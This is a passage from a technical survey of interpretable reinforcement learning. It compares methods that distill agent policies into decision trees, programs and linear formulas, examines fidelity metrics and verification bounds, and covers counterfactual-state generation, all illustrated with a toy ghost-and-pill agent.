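Li and colleagues use a slightly different conversion, in which the cost of the less likely action is log(1 + e^|z|). That gives 1.31 at (3, 4) and 0.69 at (4, 4), so the uncertain states stay in the data, but the cost still reflects only confidence.

### Soft trees, programs and state machines

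Ordinary trees can need many questions to represent a rule that combines several inputs, such as the 11 for the ghost-and-pill agent. Some researchers therefore allow questions that combine inputs. For that agent, the single question "is g − p/2 greater than 2?" would decide the action in every state. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, note that such questions make trees shallower but are harder for people to read.

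In a soft tree, each question turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability of going one way or the other, and the tree's output averages over all the leaves. A soft tree with one question could copy the ghost-and-pill agent perfectly, including its probabilities, because the agent's formula already has this form. Soft trees can be trained by gradient descent, as networks are. But in a larger tree, every leaf contributes to every decision, so a reader can't just follow a single path.

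Researchers often harden a soft tree after training it, so that each question uses one input and one threshold. The one-question tree for the ghost-and-pill agent would then be correct in at most 106 states, down from 121. The loss can be far worse in practice. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) tried a method that trains soft trees and then hardens them. The results were no better than random play, and they left the method out of their comparison.

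A program can make the calculation readable, for example "if g − p/2 > 2, advance; otherwise retreat". Verma and colleagues (2018) search for such programs using a neural network as a guide. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) describes the method as similar to DAGGER, except that it produces a program instead of a tree. Someone has to choose beforehand which operations the programs may use, and the programs can only approximate a policy that needs others. Bastani and colleagues report that neural networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole.

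None of these models shows what a recurrent agent remembers. Koul and colleagues (2019) turn the agent into a finite-state machine, a list of memory states with rules for moving between them. They train extra layers to round the agent's memory and observations to a limited set of values, then record which memory state follows which. For the maze agent that has to remember a green or purple signal, a readable machine might have one state for "saw green" and another for "saw purple". One could use it to see what the agent would do in the same place with the other memory, which is hard to work out from the original network. The rounding may change the agent's behaviour, so the machine needs checking like any other copy.

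### Copies made of linear formulas

Dispoto and colleagues' method, EXPLAIN, produces a linear policy, which scores each action by adding up weighted inputs. They collect states, action probabilities and Q-values from the original policy once, then train the copy on two goals together. The first is a high average advantage, so that the copy chooses actions with high Q-values under the original policy. The second is a small squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities. A constant η sets the weight of the second goal.

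This combination comes from a lower bound on the copy's performance, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the squared difference between the policies by 495,000. In the cart-pole and mountain-car experiments, η was 0.01 and 0.001, so the bound gives a reason for including both terms but guarantees little about the results.

The first experiment used a version of cart-pole with 100 actions, many of which pushed the cart with nearly the same force. Pure imitation requires reproducing the original's choice among these equivalent actions, which may be difficult for a linear policy. The advantage term shows that the choice doesn't matter, and adding it gave higher and steadier returns. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, small errors did little harm and imitation alone was enough.

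Dispoto and colleagues also tried EXPLAIN on a simulated financial trader. The original policy was a large collection of decision trees, which, like a neural network, is hard to read. A standard measure of feature importance rated most of its inputs as important. The linear copy put most of its weight on two: how much other traders were offering to buy at the best price, and how much they were offering to sell. It bought when the buy offers were larger and bet on a falling price when the sell offers were larger. Dispoto and colleagues call the copy's profits satisfactory in a market without transaction costs.

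That is a clear trading rule, but the method favours agreement where the original's values indicate that it matters and allows disagreement elsewhere. The copy could therefore leave out a habit that made no difference to profits. EXPLAIN also trains only on states the original visited. Dispoto and colleagues present this as an advantage over DAGGER and VIPER, which have to keep querying the original. It helps if the copy can't safely act in the environment, but it brings back the problem of copies straying into states they weren't trained on.

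A single linear formula is too simple for many policies, so Deproost and colleagues use several, each covering one region of the state space. They define the regions with a set of reference points, assigning each state to the nearest point, which divides the space into Voronoi cells. The algorithm starts with one point and one formula for the whole space. After training the formulas on the original policy's actions, it takes states far from their reference point and uses the original policy's critic to estimate the value of the formula's action in each. It then clusters the states with the lowest values, adds a reference point at the centre of each cluster, and trains again.

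They copied agents trained with TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions such as how hard to push. For comparison, they also ran a version that placed new points at random. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Network's return | Return, critic-driven | Return, random | Regions, critic-driven | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
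| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

Using the critic mainly reduced the number of regions needed. With about a third to a half as many regions, the copies did roughly as well as the random version, and on the walker they did better, though still far worse than the network. The algorithm picks states with low values, but the formula's choice of action may not be the cause. A lander about to crash has a low value whatever it does. Comparing the value of the formula's action with that of the network's action would show where the copy is worse.

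With few regions, the result is easy to question. One mountain-car copy had only three. In the region around the bottom of the valley, the force was

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position and v its velocity, with positive numbers to the right. At x = −0.5, a stationary car gets F = −0.64, a push to the left. If it were already moving right at 0.03, F would be 0.55, a push to the right. The switch comes at about v = 0.016, so the formula roughly pushes the car the way it's already going, which builds up momentum. The walker's copies had well over a hundred such formulas, each with 24 inputs, and its diagram told even the researchers little. The returns in the table also don't show how often a copy's actions match the network's.

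### Training a tree instead of copying one

If the aim is a readable agent, it may not be necessary to train a network and then copy it. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) trains a tree directly with DTPO, an adaptation of PPO. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it plays for 10,000 steps, and a neural critic, needed only during training, helps estimate which actions turned out better than expected. The algorithm raises the probabilities of those actions, lowers the others, and fits a whole new tree to the adjusted probabilities. It keeps the new tree only if it improves on the old one by the training measure. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree it has found, with each leaf set to choose its most likely action.

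They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, allowing at most 16 leaves. These four show the pattern, with average returns over three training runs:

| Task | DQN network | VIPER's copy of it | PPO network | DTPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 306 | 367 | 493 | 494 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −149 | −628 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 0 | 53.2 | 49.3 |

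VIPER's trees tended to succeed or fail along with the networks they copied. The tree's zero in 3D navigation makes it a failure as a usable agent, but it could still be a good explanation of the network, since a faithful copy of a useless policy should also be useless.

Some of DTPO's trees are very easy to read. The one for cart-pole essentially pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning if the pole is also turning that way. The tree for a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down, has 29 nodes, and Vos and Verwer could explain only parts of it.

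Their 2023 paper shows why direct training can beat copying when trees have to be small. On the 12 × 12 frozen lake, where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, they gave VIPER a perfect policy to copy and allowed it eight leaves. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and a tree optimised directly for return scored 0.68. The perfect policy often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its leaves on that area, which its own tree never reached. In 3D navigation, an exact copy of the perfect policy needed 68 questions, but a different tree played equally well with seven.

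The seven-question tree is the better choice for anyone who wants an agent they can understand. It doesn't help someone predict a network already in use, because the tree can play well without acting like the network. Suppose direct training on the ghost-and-pill game produced the rule "advance when the ghost is at least 5 steps away", and this rule scored as many points as the original network. At (5, 10), the rule advances, but the network's z is −2, so the network retreats with probability 0.88.

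## How closely the copies match the original network

The rule "advance when the ghost is at least 5 steps away" gives the wrong action at (5, 10), but one mistake doesn't show how good a copy of the network it is. For that, researchers usually report fidelity, the share of states on which the surrogate policy and the original network choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states in S where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states in S)

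Here π is the original network, π̂ is the surrogate policy, and S is a set of states that somebody has to choose. Suppose the ghost-and-pill agent only ever meets pills at distances 3, 4 and 5, with the ghost at any distance:

| States counted | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Pill at 3, 4 or 5 | 32 of 33 | 97% |
| All states | 106 of 121 | 88% |
| Pill at 10 | 8 of 11 | 73% |

The single disagreement in the first row is at (4, 3), where z is 0.5 and the network advances. With the pill at 10, the network retreats until the ghost is 8 steps away, while the tree already advances at 5. Someone who saw the tree and the 97% agreement would probably conclude, wrongly, that the pill doesn't matter. The 97% is a fair guide to this agent in ordinary play but not to what it would do if the pill were far away.

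The fidelity in the first row also weights all 33 states equally. If the agent spent a fifth of its time at (4, 3), fidelity weighted by visits would be 80%.

Some of the agreement reflects only how often the network advances. A rule that always advances matches the network in 19 of those 33 states, or 58%, and would match more often if the agent rarely retreated. Fidelity also compares only the chosen actions, not their probabilities. With the ghost at 5, moving the pill from 3 to 5 lowers the network's probability of advancing from 0.82 to 0.62. The network still advances, so the tree counts as matching it in both states, even though the pill's position cannot affect the tree's output.

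### Grids and held-out frames

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, copied DQN agents into decision trees and measured the match in two ways. One was fidelity over an evenly spaced grid of states. For the other, they started the network and the tree from the same states, let each play on, and compared the returns:

error = √(average of (V_network(s) − V_tree(s))²) / max |V_tree(s)|

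Two policies can act differently even when the error between them is zero. At the fork that Yau and colleagues describe, going up twice and going down twice both earn 2, but the policies differ on the first move.

In mountain car, Dahlin and colleagues checked fidelity on 10,000 grid states and returns from 400. The fidelity of ordinary trees rose steadily as their depth increased from 2 to 9 levels of questions. The error in returns hardly changed with depth, and fidelity better predicted how well a tree would play.

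The connection was weaker in cart-pole. Episodes start with the cart nearly centred and the pole nearly upright, and a good controller keeps them there. The grid, however, extended to positions and angles at which the episode ends. The researchers suggest that many grid states rarely occur in play.

They also copied agents that drove a racing car from 96 × 96 images. Images that size have too many pixels to test on a grid, so they used held-out frames, on which trees with at least 16 levels matched the network almost perfectly for each single track. But they had split the frames at random, so the test frames came from the same ten episodes as the training frames. High scores on such similar frames show little about how a tree would handle parts of the road the network never reached while driving.

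### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) found that two policies for balancing a pole on a cart can earn exactly the same return but behave quite differently. They used TD3 to train a network that could apply any force between −3 and 3, then copied it into a decision tree with at most seven levels. While collecting examples for the tree, they added random noise to the network's actions so that the examples would also include recoveries from near-falls. They gave the tree the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity as an extra input, so that a single split could depend on both.

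The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, so its return equalled the network's. But the network makes small, smooth corrections and holds the pole almost still. The tree has one fixed force per leaf, and it switches rapidly between pushing left and pushing right while the pole swings. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the rapid switching could wear out real hardware. The tree is also a poor guide to how the network's force would change if the pole leaned slightly further, because the tree's force stays the same until some input crosses a threshold.

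Counting identical actions isn't a useful measure of how closely a tree matches the network, because a tree can produce only as many different forces as it has leaves. The researchers instead use squared error and correlation, and show a close match in a plot but give no number for it. Some of their other numbers can't be right. They report that the pole swings to about 0.5 radians on either side, but an episode ends at 0.209 radians. They also call the bounded swing a mathematical proof of stability, but they only observed it in 50 episodes.

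### Training for agreement

Because VIPER concentrates on states where a wrong action would be expensive, its trees can miss habits that cost nothing. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a tree often fails to explain the agent it came from. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft II, they put the success rate of VIPER's explanations at about 40%. Their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

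score = U − η(π(a | s) − π̂(a | s))²

U is the return and η sets the strength of the penalty. If the network gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the copy gives it 0.2, the penalty is 0.49η. (EXPLAIN's penalty has the same form.)

In practice, FIPE approximates this. A mixture of the network and the current copy plays the game, the algorithm fits a new copy to the enlarged data, and the new copy replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The algorithm also keeps a ranked list of up to ten candidates and compares them in short tests after every round, so one lucky test is less likely to decide the final choice.

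Liu and colleagues tried this on battles with three units per side and eight units per side. They also used two other kinds of copy that work by comparing a state with stored examples, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines:

| Copy | Fidelity, 3 v 3 | Games won, 3 v 3 | Fidelity, 8 v 8 | Games won, 8 v 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGER tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
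| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The penalty raised the tree's fidelity by almost 18 points over DAGGER's in the small battle, but by only 2.4 points in the large one. The paper argues that disagreement between the copy and the network should vanish as the data grow. That can only happen if the copy can represent the network's policy, and the FIPE tree still chose a different action from the network in about a fifth of the states.

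In the last two columns, the VIPER tree and the support vector machine had nearly the same fidelity, 76.5% and 76.9%, but one won almost none of its games while the other won more than three quarters. Winning evidently depended far more on which states a copy got wrong than on how many.

### Larger trees and better inputs

Bigger decision trees can match a network more closely, but the gains shrink as the trees grow. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used trees to copy networks that steer a team of five drones on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones send each other messages from a vocabulary of 128 symbols and try to capture three targets without colliding. Farooq and Iqbal trained each drone's tree on 100,000 of the network's decisions and measured fidelity on another 20,000. Fidelity was 91.2% with 10 levels,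 95.4% with 12, 97.9% with 15 and 98.3% with 20. Going from 15 to 20 levels added only 0.4 points, while the number of questions in the tree rose from about 1,800 to about 4,200.

The tree's 1,800 questions are too many to read in practice, but a person can follow a single decision, which passes through at most 15 of them. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves. An auditor who does this learns how the tree makes a few decisions but has to trust the rest of it.

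The choice of inputs made a bigger difference than the tree's last few levels. With the 14 raw numbers each drone observes, a 15-level tree reached only 78.2%. Adding distances and other spatial quantities brought it to 89.4%, information about messages to 94.7%, and details of the task to 97.9%. Part of the shortfall with the raw numbers was unavoidable, because they leave out the messages the network receives.

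Fidelity also depends on the network being copied. Two other teams of drones were about as successful but sent messages made of continuous numbers, which the researchers had to sort into 128 groups before fitting the trees. Fidelity for those teams was 86.3% and 84.7%.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, went in the opposite direction and cut large trees down. They began with up to 1,024 leaves. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones in batches, and undoes a cut if the return falls too far. These are some of the steps for a lunar lander that can vary its thrust continuously:

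| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, but returns varied so much between episodes (standard deviations of roughly 90 to 160) that the order of neighbouring rows means little. For another version of the lander, the unpruned tree scored 233 and the network it copied scored 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better, which would mean that the tree scored higher because it acted differently from the network.

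The experiments measured return and number of leaves, not agreement with the network, so they can't show how much pruning reduced fidelity. There is reason to expect a reduction in the states that counterfactual queries concern, because the method first removes the rules that the policy uses least. For example, if the pill is always at 3, 4 or 5, pruning by visits could reduce the exact 11-question copy of the ghost-and-pill network to the single question about the ghost. The pruned copy would then choose a different action from the network in one of the 33 visited states and in 14 of the other 88.

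### What a proof about the tree covers

The ghost-and-pill tree never advances when the ghost is fewer than 5 steps away. This is easy to prove because the tree's only test rules it out. But the network advances in 6 of the 55 states where the ghost is that close, so the result doesn't hold for the network.

A guarantee proved for a tree applies to the network only if there is a limit on how much the two disagree. It would be enough to show that they choose the same action in every state the proof covers. For continuous actions, they could differ by up to some amount δ, provided the proof still holds when every action is off by that much. Both options require proving something about the network itself, which is the main thing the tree was built to avoid.

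Farooq and Iqbal give a weaker limit that needs only average fidelity. Start the tree and the network in the same state, with the same chance events. Until their first disagreement, they take the same actions and pass through the same states. If they disagree in a fraction ε of the states they visit, the chance of any disagreement within H steps is at most Hε, so

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

where p is the probability that something bad happens during the episode.

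For the drones, the researchers translated the trees into a program for the tool PRISM, which calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision, below the 1% safety limit. But with ε = 0.021 and H = 200 steps, the upper bound on the network's collision probability is about 4.2. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

To guarantee the 1% limit, ε would have to be at most (0.01 − 0.003)/200 = 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. A test on 20,000 states could not establish a rate that low, even if it found no disagreements. The requirement is about five times stricter for a team of five drones than for one, because any of the five can be the first to depart from its tree.

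The 0.3% is an estimate. The PRISM model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, to allow for leaves that fit their examples imperfectly, and it represents the other drones by statistics from 1,000 trial runs. The researchers don't claim that the estimate is conservative. Their allowance for error in larger teams also contradicts the paper's statement that the total is still well below the 1% limit. Seven drones form 21 pairs that might collide, and an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair comes to 1.68 points, which exceeds the limit on its own.

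The better evidence comes from running the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% the model predicted. The model was less accurate on success: it predicted that the team would capture every target in 43.8% of episodes, and the actual figure was 48.2%. Most disagreements between the trees and the networks (68%) occurred where at least three other drones were in range, and only 7% occurred within two steps of another drone, which may be why the collision figures were so close. The 10,000 episodes are good evidence that drones controlled by the networks seldom collide from randomly chosen starting positions, but that evidence doesn't depend on the trees.

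### SILVER and ReShap

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 for simple tasks with two actions. It relies on Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among its inputs: an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input joins a selection of the others. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to Atari games:

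1. Let the original network play 1,000 episodes, and compress each stack of images into 16 numbers with a convolutional network.
2. Calculate the 16 Shapley values for every state, and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For every pair of clusters, find the recorded state whose Shapley values lie most nearly halfway between the two centres.
4. Run the original network on these boundary states to get its actions, and fit a readable model to the results.

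The original SILVER inferred the labels in step 4 from the clusters, so querying the network for them is a clear improvement. But the procedure produces very few examples, since Ms. Pac-Man's 9 actions give only 36 pairs and Road Runner's 18 give 153. The clusters are also not guaranteed to correspond to one action each, so the halfway states may not lie near the network's real decision boundaries.

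Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, abandon the boundary states and fit the readable model to every state the network visited. Shapley values now serve only to describe which inputs matter. They compared trees with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the highest, and with linear regression, which computes a single number and rounds it to the number of an action. This table gives each copy's return as a share of the original's:

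| Game and training method | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

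Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities when they are only labels. In one worked example it produces 6.76, which rounds to action 7, but action 7 is not meaningfully between actions 6 and 8. The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those agents took the same action throughout, so every copy matched them trivially.

Both papers found that fidelity and return can come apart:

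| Original and copy | Fidelity | Copy's return |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man PPO, logistic regression (Qian and Zhao) | 82.9% | clearly below the original's |
| Road Runner DQN, tree (Qian and Zhao) | 54.7% | slightly above the original's |
| Lunar lander DQN, tree (ReShap) | 78.0% | 45.6% of the original's |
| Lunar lander DQN, logistic regression (ReShap) | 73.0% | 198.4% of the original's |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the copy is meant to replace the network, but not if it is meant to predict the network's actions, since a copy that scores twice as much as the original must be acting differently. They also describe the copies as consistent with the network's behaviour because every training label comes from the network. But a small model may fail to reproduce those labels, and these copies disagreed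 with the network in 22% and 27% of the lander's states.

The Atari trees are also hard to interpret. The first test in one of them is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 represents. Finding out what such a tree would do if a ghost were further away requires editing the picture, compressing it into the 16 numbers and running the tree, which is no easier than running the original network on the edited picture. The lander's trees don't have this problem because their inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

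In each paper's user study, people saw states from Ms. Pac-Man and used a decision tree to work out the action. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. Both studies scored the answers against the tree's output, not the network's. They therefore test whether people can follow a tree, and someone who does so perfectly gets full marks even where the network would act differently. If people predict a tree's action correctly 95% of the time and the tree matches the network 78% of the time, they could be right about the network anywhere from 73% to 83% of the time, depending on how much their errors overlap with the tree's. Scoring the same answers against the network's actions would have measured this directly.

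### Letting a language model describe the tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAGGER to copy the agent into a decision tree. For a given state, they extract the path of questions that leads to the action and give it to a language model, along with a description of the task and some examples. The language model then writes an explanation in ordinary English, so people don't have to read the tree.

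The path can reveal more than the action does. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, one engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble, and another clears rubble as soon as it finds some. In one state, both go east. The first engineer's path consists mainly of questions about unexplored rooms, while the second's consists mainly of questions about rubble, so the language model can describe different intentions behind the same move.

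A human expert checked GPT-4's predictions of the agents' next actions, with 20 samples for each setting. The comparison methods gave the language model either a list of observed states and actions or no information about past behaviour:

| Agent and situation | Tree path | Observed states and actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first, long-term goal | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue first, short-term goal | 40% | 75% | 65% |
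| Rescue first, ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Explore first, long-term goal | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Explore first, short-term goal | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Explore first, ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |

The path helped most with the agent that explored first, whose behaviour a language model would be less likely to guess from common sense. In one of the six settings, providing the path gave worse results than providing no information. The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, so Zhang and colleagues knew the true reasons for each action. But a tree can probably copy hand-written rules more easily than it can copy a trained network, so the results may be better than they would be for a network.

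An explanation of a network's action can be wrong because the tree chooses a different action from the network, or because the language model adds something that isn't in the tree. At (5, 10), the one-question ghost-and-pill tree advances but the network retreats. A language model might write that the agent "advances because the ghost is far enough away for it to reach the pill safely", but the tree has no question about the pill, so the part about reaching it is the language model's guess. Running the network on the state would immediately reveal the wrong action. A wrong reason for a correct action is harder to catch, because someone has to compare the sentence with the path through the tree and then query the network on states where the supposed reason no longer applies.

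## Finding the smallest change of state that changes the action

To test a supposed reason for an action, someone needs a state in which the network acts differently. A counterfactual state is the closest such state to the one in question. If the network chooses a in state s and someone asks about a′, the task is to

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where d measures how far apart two states are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced this kind of search for classifiers in 2017. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, most later methods for classifiers follow the same pattern: they combine the wanted output, closeness and other qualities into one score, and optimise it over the training data.

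For the ghost-and-pill agent, the calculation is short. The agent advances when z = g − p/2 − 2 is above 0, and at (3, 4) z is −1. The quickest way to raise z is to add 1 to the ghost's distance for every half step taken off the pill's. Going 0.8 of the way along (1, −0.5) leads to (3.8, 3.6), where z is exactly 0. That point is only 0.89 away from (3, 4) in a straight line, but the game has only whole-number distances. Rounding gives (4, 4), where z is still 0 and the agent still retreats. The states that do change the action are a little further off:

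| State | What changes | z | Straight-line distance | Reason it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Ghost one step further, pill one step nearer | 0.5 | 1.41 | The balance of ghost and pill was slightly wrong |
| (5, 4) | Ghost two steps further | 1 | 2 | The ghost was too close |
| (3, 1) | Pill three steps nearer | 0.5 | 3 | The pill was too far away |

All three describe the network correctly, and the choice of d determines which one a user sees. Under straight-line distance, (4, 3) is the closest. If d adds up the steps, (4, 3) and (5, 4) tie at 2. If d counts how many inputs change, (5, 4) and (3, 1) are both closer than (4, 3). If d adds up the steps but a step of pill distance counts only a quarter as much as a step of ghost distance, (3, 1) is the closest, at 0.75. Nothing in the network determines which weights are right, and the choice gets harder when the inputs are in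 different units, such as positions and speeds.

Larger networks also slow the search. Bastani and colleagues' tool could take minutes per state for a network with seven inputs, and an Atari agent has thousands of inputs. Researchers therefore use approximate searches, which may miss the closest state or return one where the action doesn't change.

### Changes nobody can see

With images, solving the problem exactly could be worse than solving it roughly. Take an agent that receives four greyscale frames of 80 × 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that its z is a weighted sum of the pixels, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that z is currently −1. Now raise each pixel with a positive weight by one brightness level out of 255, and lower each of the others by one. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) Each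 pixel contributes almost nothing, but together they add

25,600 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.004

to z, which is just enough to change the action. Nobody looking at the screen would notice.

Painting out a ghost made of 120 pixels could also change the action. If each of those pixels changed by the full range in the direction that raises z, z would rise by 1.2. But the straight-line distance to the picture without the ghost is about 11, compared with 0.63 for the picture with the invisible change, so a search for the nearest picture would return the invisible change. Counting changed pixels instead would rule that change out, but changing any 101 suitable pixels scattered over the screen would then count as a smaller change than painting out the ghost.

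Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations. Over small changes, real networks often behave roughly like a single weighted sum, so many tiny effects can add up in the same way. The altered picture is a correct answer to the formal problem, since the network does choose a′ there. It shows that the network is sensitive to a pattern the game never draws, but not how ghosts affect the network's choice.

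In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues applied the Contrastive Explanation Method, a pixel-level search designed for classifiers, to Atari frames. Even after extensive tuning, the method either returned the original frame or covered it in specks that looked like snow. They also warn against judging a counterfactual state by the probability the network assigns to a′, because that probability can be high both for an image with an imperceptible change and for one that people immediately recognize as fake.

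A simple way to avoid fake pictures is to choose among frames the game has already produced. Olson and colleagues stored 25 million steps of play and, among the frames where the agent took a different action, looked for the one whose network activations were closest to those of the original frame. The frames they found were often not close to the original. In some, many aliens had appeared or vanished, or the game had restarted. The stored play also included random actions, so such a search requires checking that the network itself chose the recorded action.

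### Drawing a new frame

In their main method, Olson and colleagues generate a new frame instead. They start with an agent whose earlier layers turn the screen into 256 activations, h, and whose last layer turns h into action probabilities. They keep the agent's weights fixed and train several other networks around it.

An encoder E compresses the frame to 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Training reduces the difference between the redrawn frame and the original:

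reconstruction loss = average of ‖G(E(s), π(s)) − s‖²

With this loss alone, the generator learned to ignore the action probabilities, because the encoding already told it everything it needed. Changing the probabilities would then leave the picture as it was. So the researchers added a discriminator D, which tries to work out the action probabilities from the encoding. They train the encoder to keep D guessing:

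adversarial loss = −λ × average of H(D(E(s)))

H is entropy, which is highest when D predicts that all actions are equally likely. The resulting encoding is action-invariant, meaning that it leaves out whatever would reveal the action. In a picture version of the ghost-and-pill game, it might keep the walls of the maze but not the ghost's distance. The distance the generator draws would then have to depend on the probabilities, with a nearby ghost for "retreat" and a distant one for "advance".

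The constant λ sets how much the encoder has to leave out. Too small a value makes the changes almost imperceptible, and too large a value distorts the frames. Olson and colleagues set λ to 50 for most agents and to 100 for a Space Invaders agent they had made unable to see its own ship.

The generator would have had little training on inputs that give one action probability 1, because the agent rarely produces them. Instead of requesting a′ that way, the researchers train one more pair of networks, a Wasserstein autoencoder, which compresses the 256 activations to a code w of 128 numbers and expands them again. Training keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution, so a point between two familiar codes is more likely to represent something sensible too. An agent that acted on the expanded activations scored as well as the original, so the code evidently kept the information that mattered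 for play.

The search starts from the code w₀ of the current state and uses gradient descent to minimise

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − P(a′ | w))

where P(a′ | w) is the probability the agent's last layer gives to a′ after the code is expanded. The term with the logarithm falls as a′ becomes more likely. Finally, the generator draws a frame from the original encoding and the new action probabilities.

This formula replaces the requirement that the action change with a trade-off, so the best point may leave the action unchanged. For the ghost-and-pill agent, with the two distances in place of w, the best point is about (3.15, 3.92). The probability of advancing there is 0.31, up from 0.27, so the agent still retreats. The logarithm term would need more than 3.2 times its weight for the best point to change the action. Codes in an Atari agent are on a different scale, so the search may well change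 the action there, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Some of the resulting pictures are informative. In Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes, one picture showed that the agent would jump up and to the left if it had already visited the cube on the upper right. Other pictures make no sense. In a submarine game that only ever has one submarine, the generator once drew two. Small objects are a particular problem because leaving out a shot, which covers very few pixels, barely affects the reconstruction loss, while small errors across thousands of background pixels add up. To counter this, the researchers ignore errors of up to two brightness levels, but shots still vanish occasionally.

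They also tested what each part of the method contributes. When they gave the generator the code w instead of the action probabilities, the frames looked good but usually didn't change at all. When they kept the encoder and discriminator but nudged the probabilities by hand instead of using the search, the frames looked as good as with the full method and showed a small, meaningful change.

### Treating each action as a kind of picture

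*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues) uses a simpler method. It sorts an agent's frames by the action the agent chose, then uses StarGAN, an existing system for translating between several kinds of picture, to turn a "left" frame into a "right" frame. Programs that turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras work in the same way, learning from a collection of each and keeping the background as it is.

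The generator takes a frame and a target action, and returns a new frame, G(s, a′). A discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and also to predict which action the agent would choose. Training gives the generator three goals:

- The discriminator should take the new frame for a real one.
- The discriminator should predict a′ for it, which means a low value of −log D(a′ | G(s, a′)).
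- Translating the frame back to the original action should restore it, which means a low value of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, the sum of the differences between pixels.

The return trip has ten times the weight of the predicted action. It is meant to keep changes small, but it never compares the new frame with the original directly. A generator that flipped every picture from left to right would meet this requirement perfectly, because flipping twice restores the original. For an agent that has to choose between left and right, the flipped frame might look real and also lead to the other action, despite being a very large change. In practice, the changes were smaller than with the earlier method. Between 45% and 73% of the pixel values in Pac-Man frames stayed exactly the same, compared with 32% or 33%.

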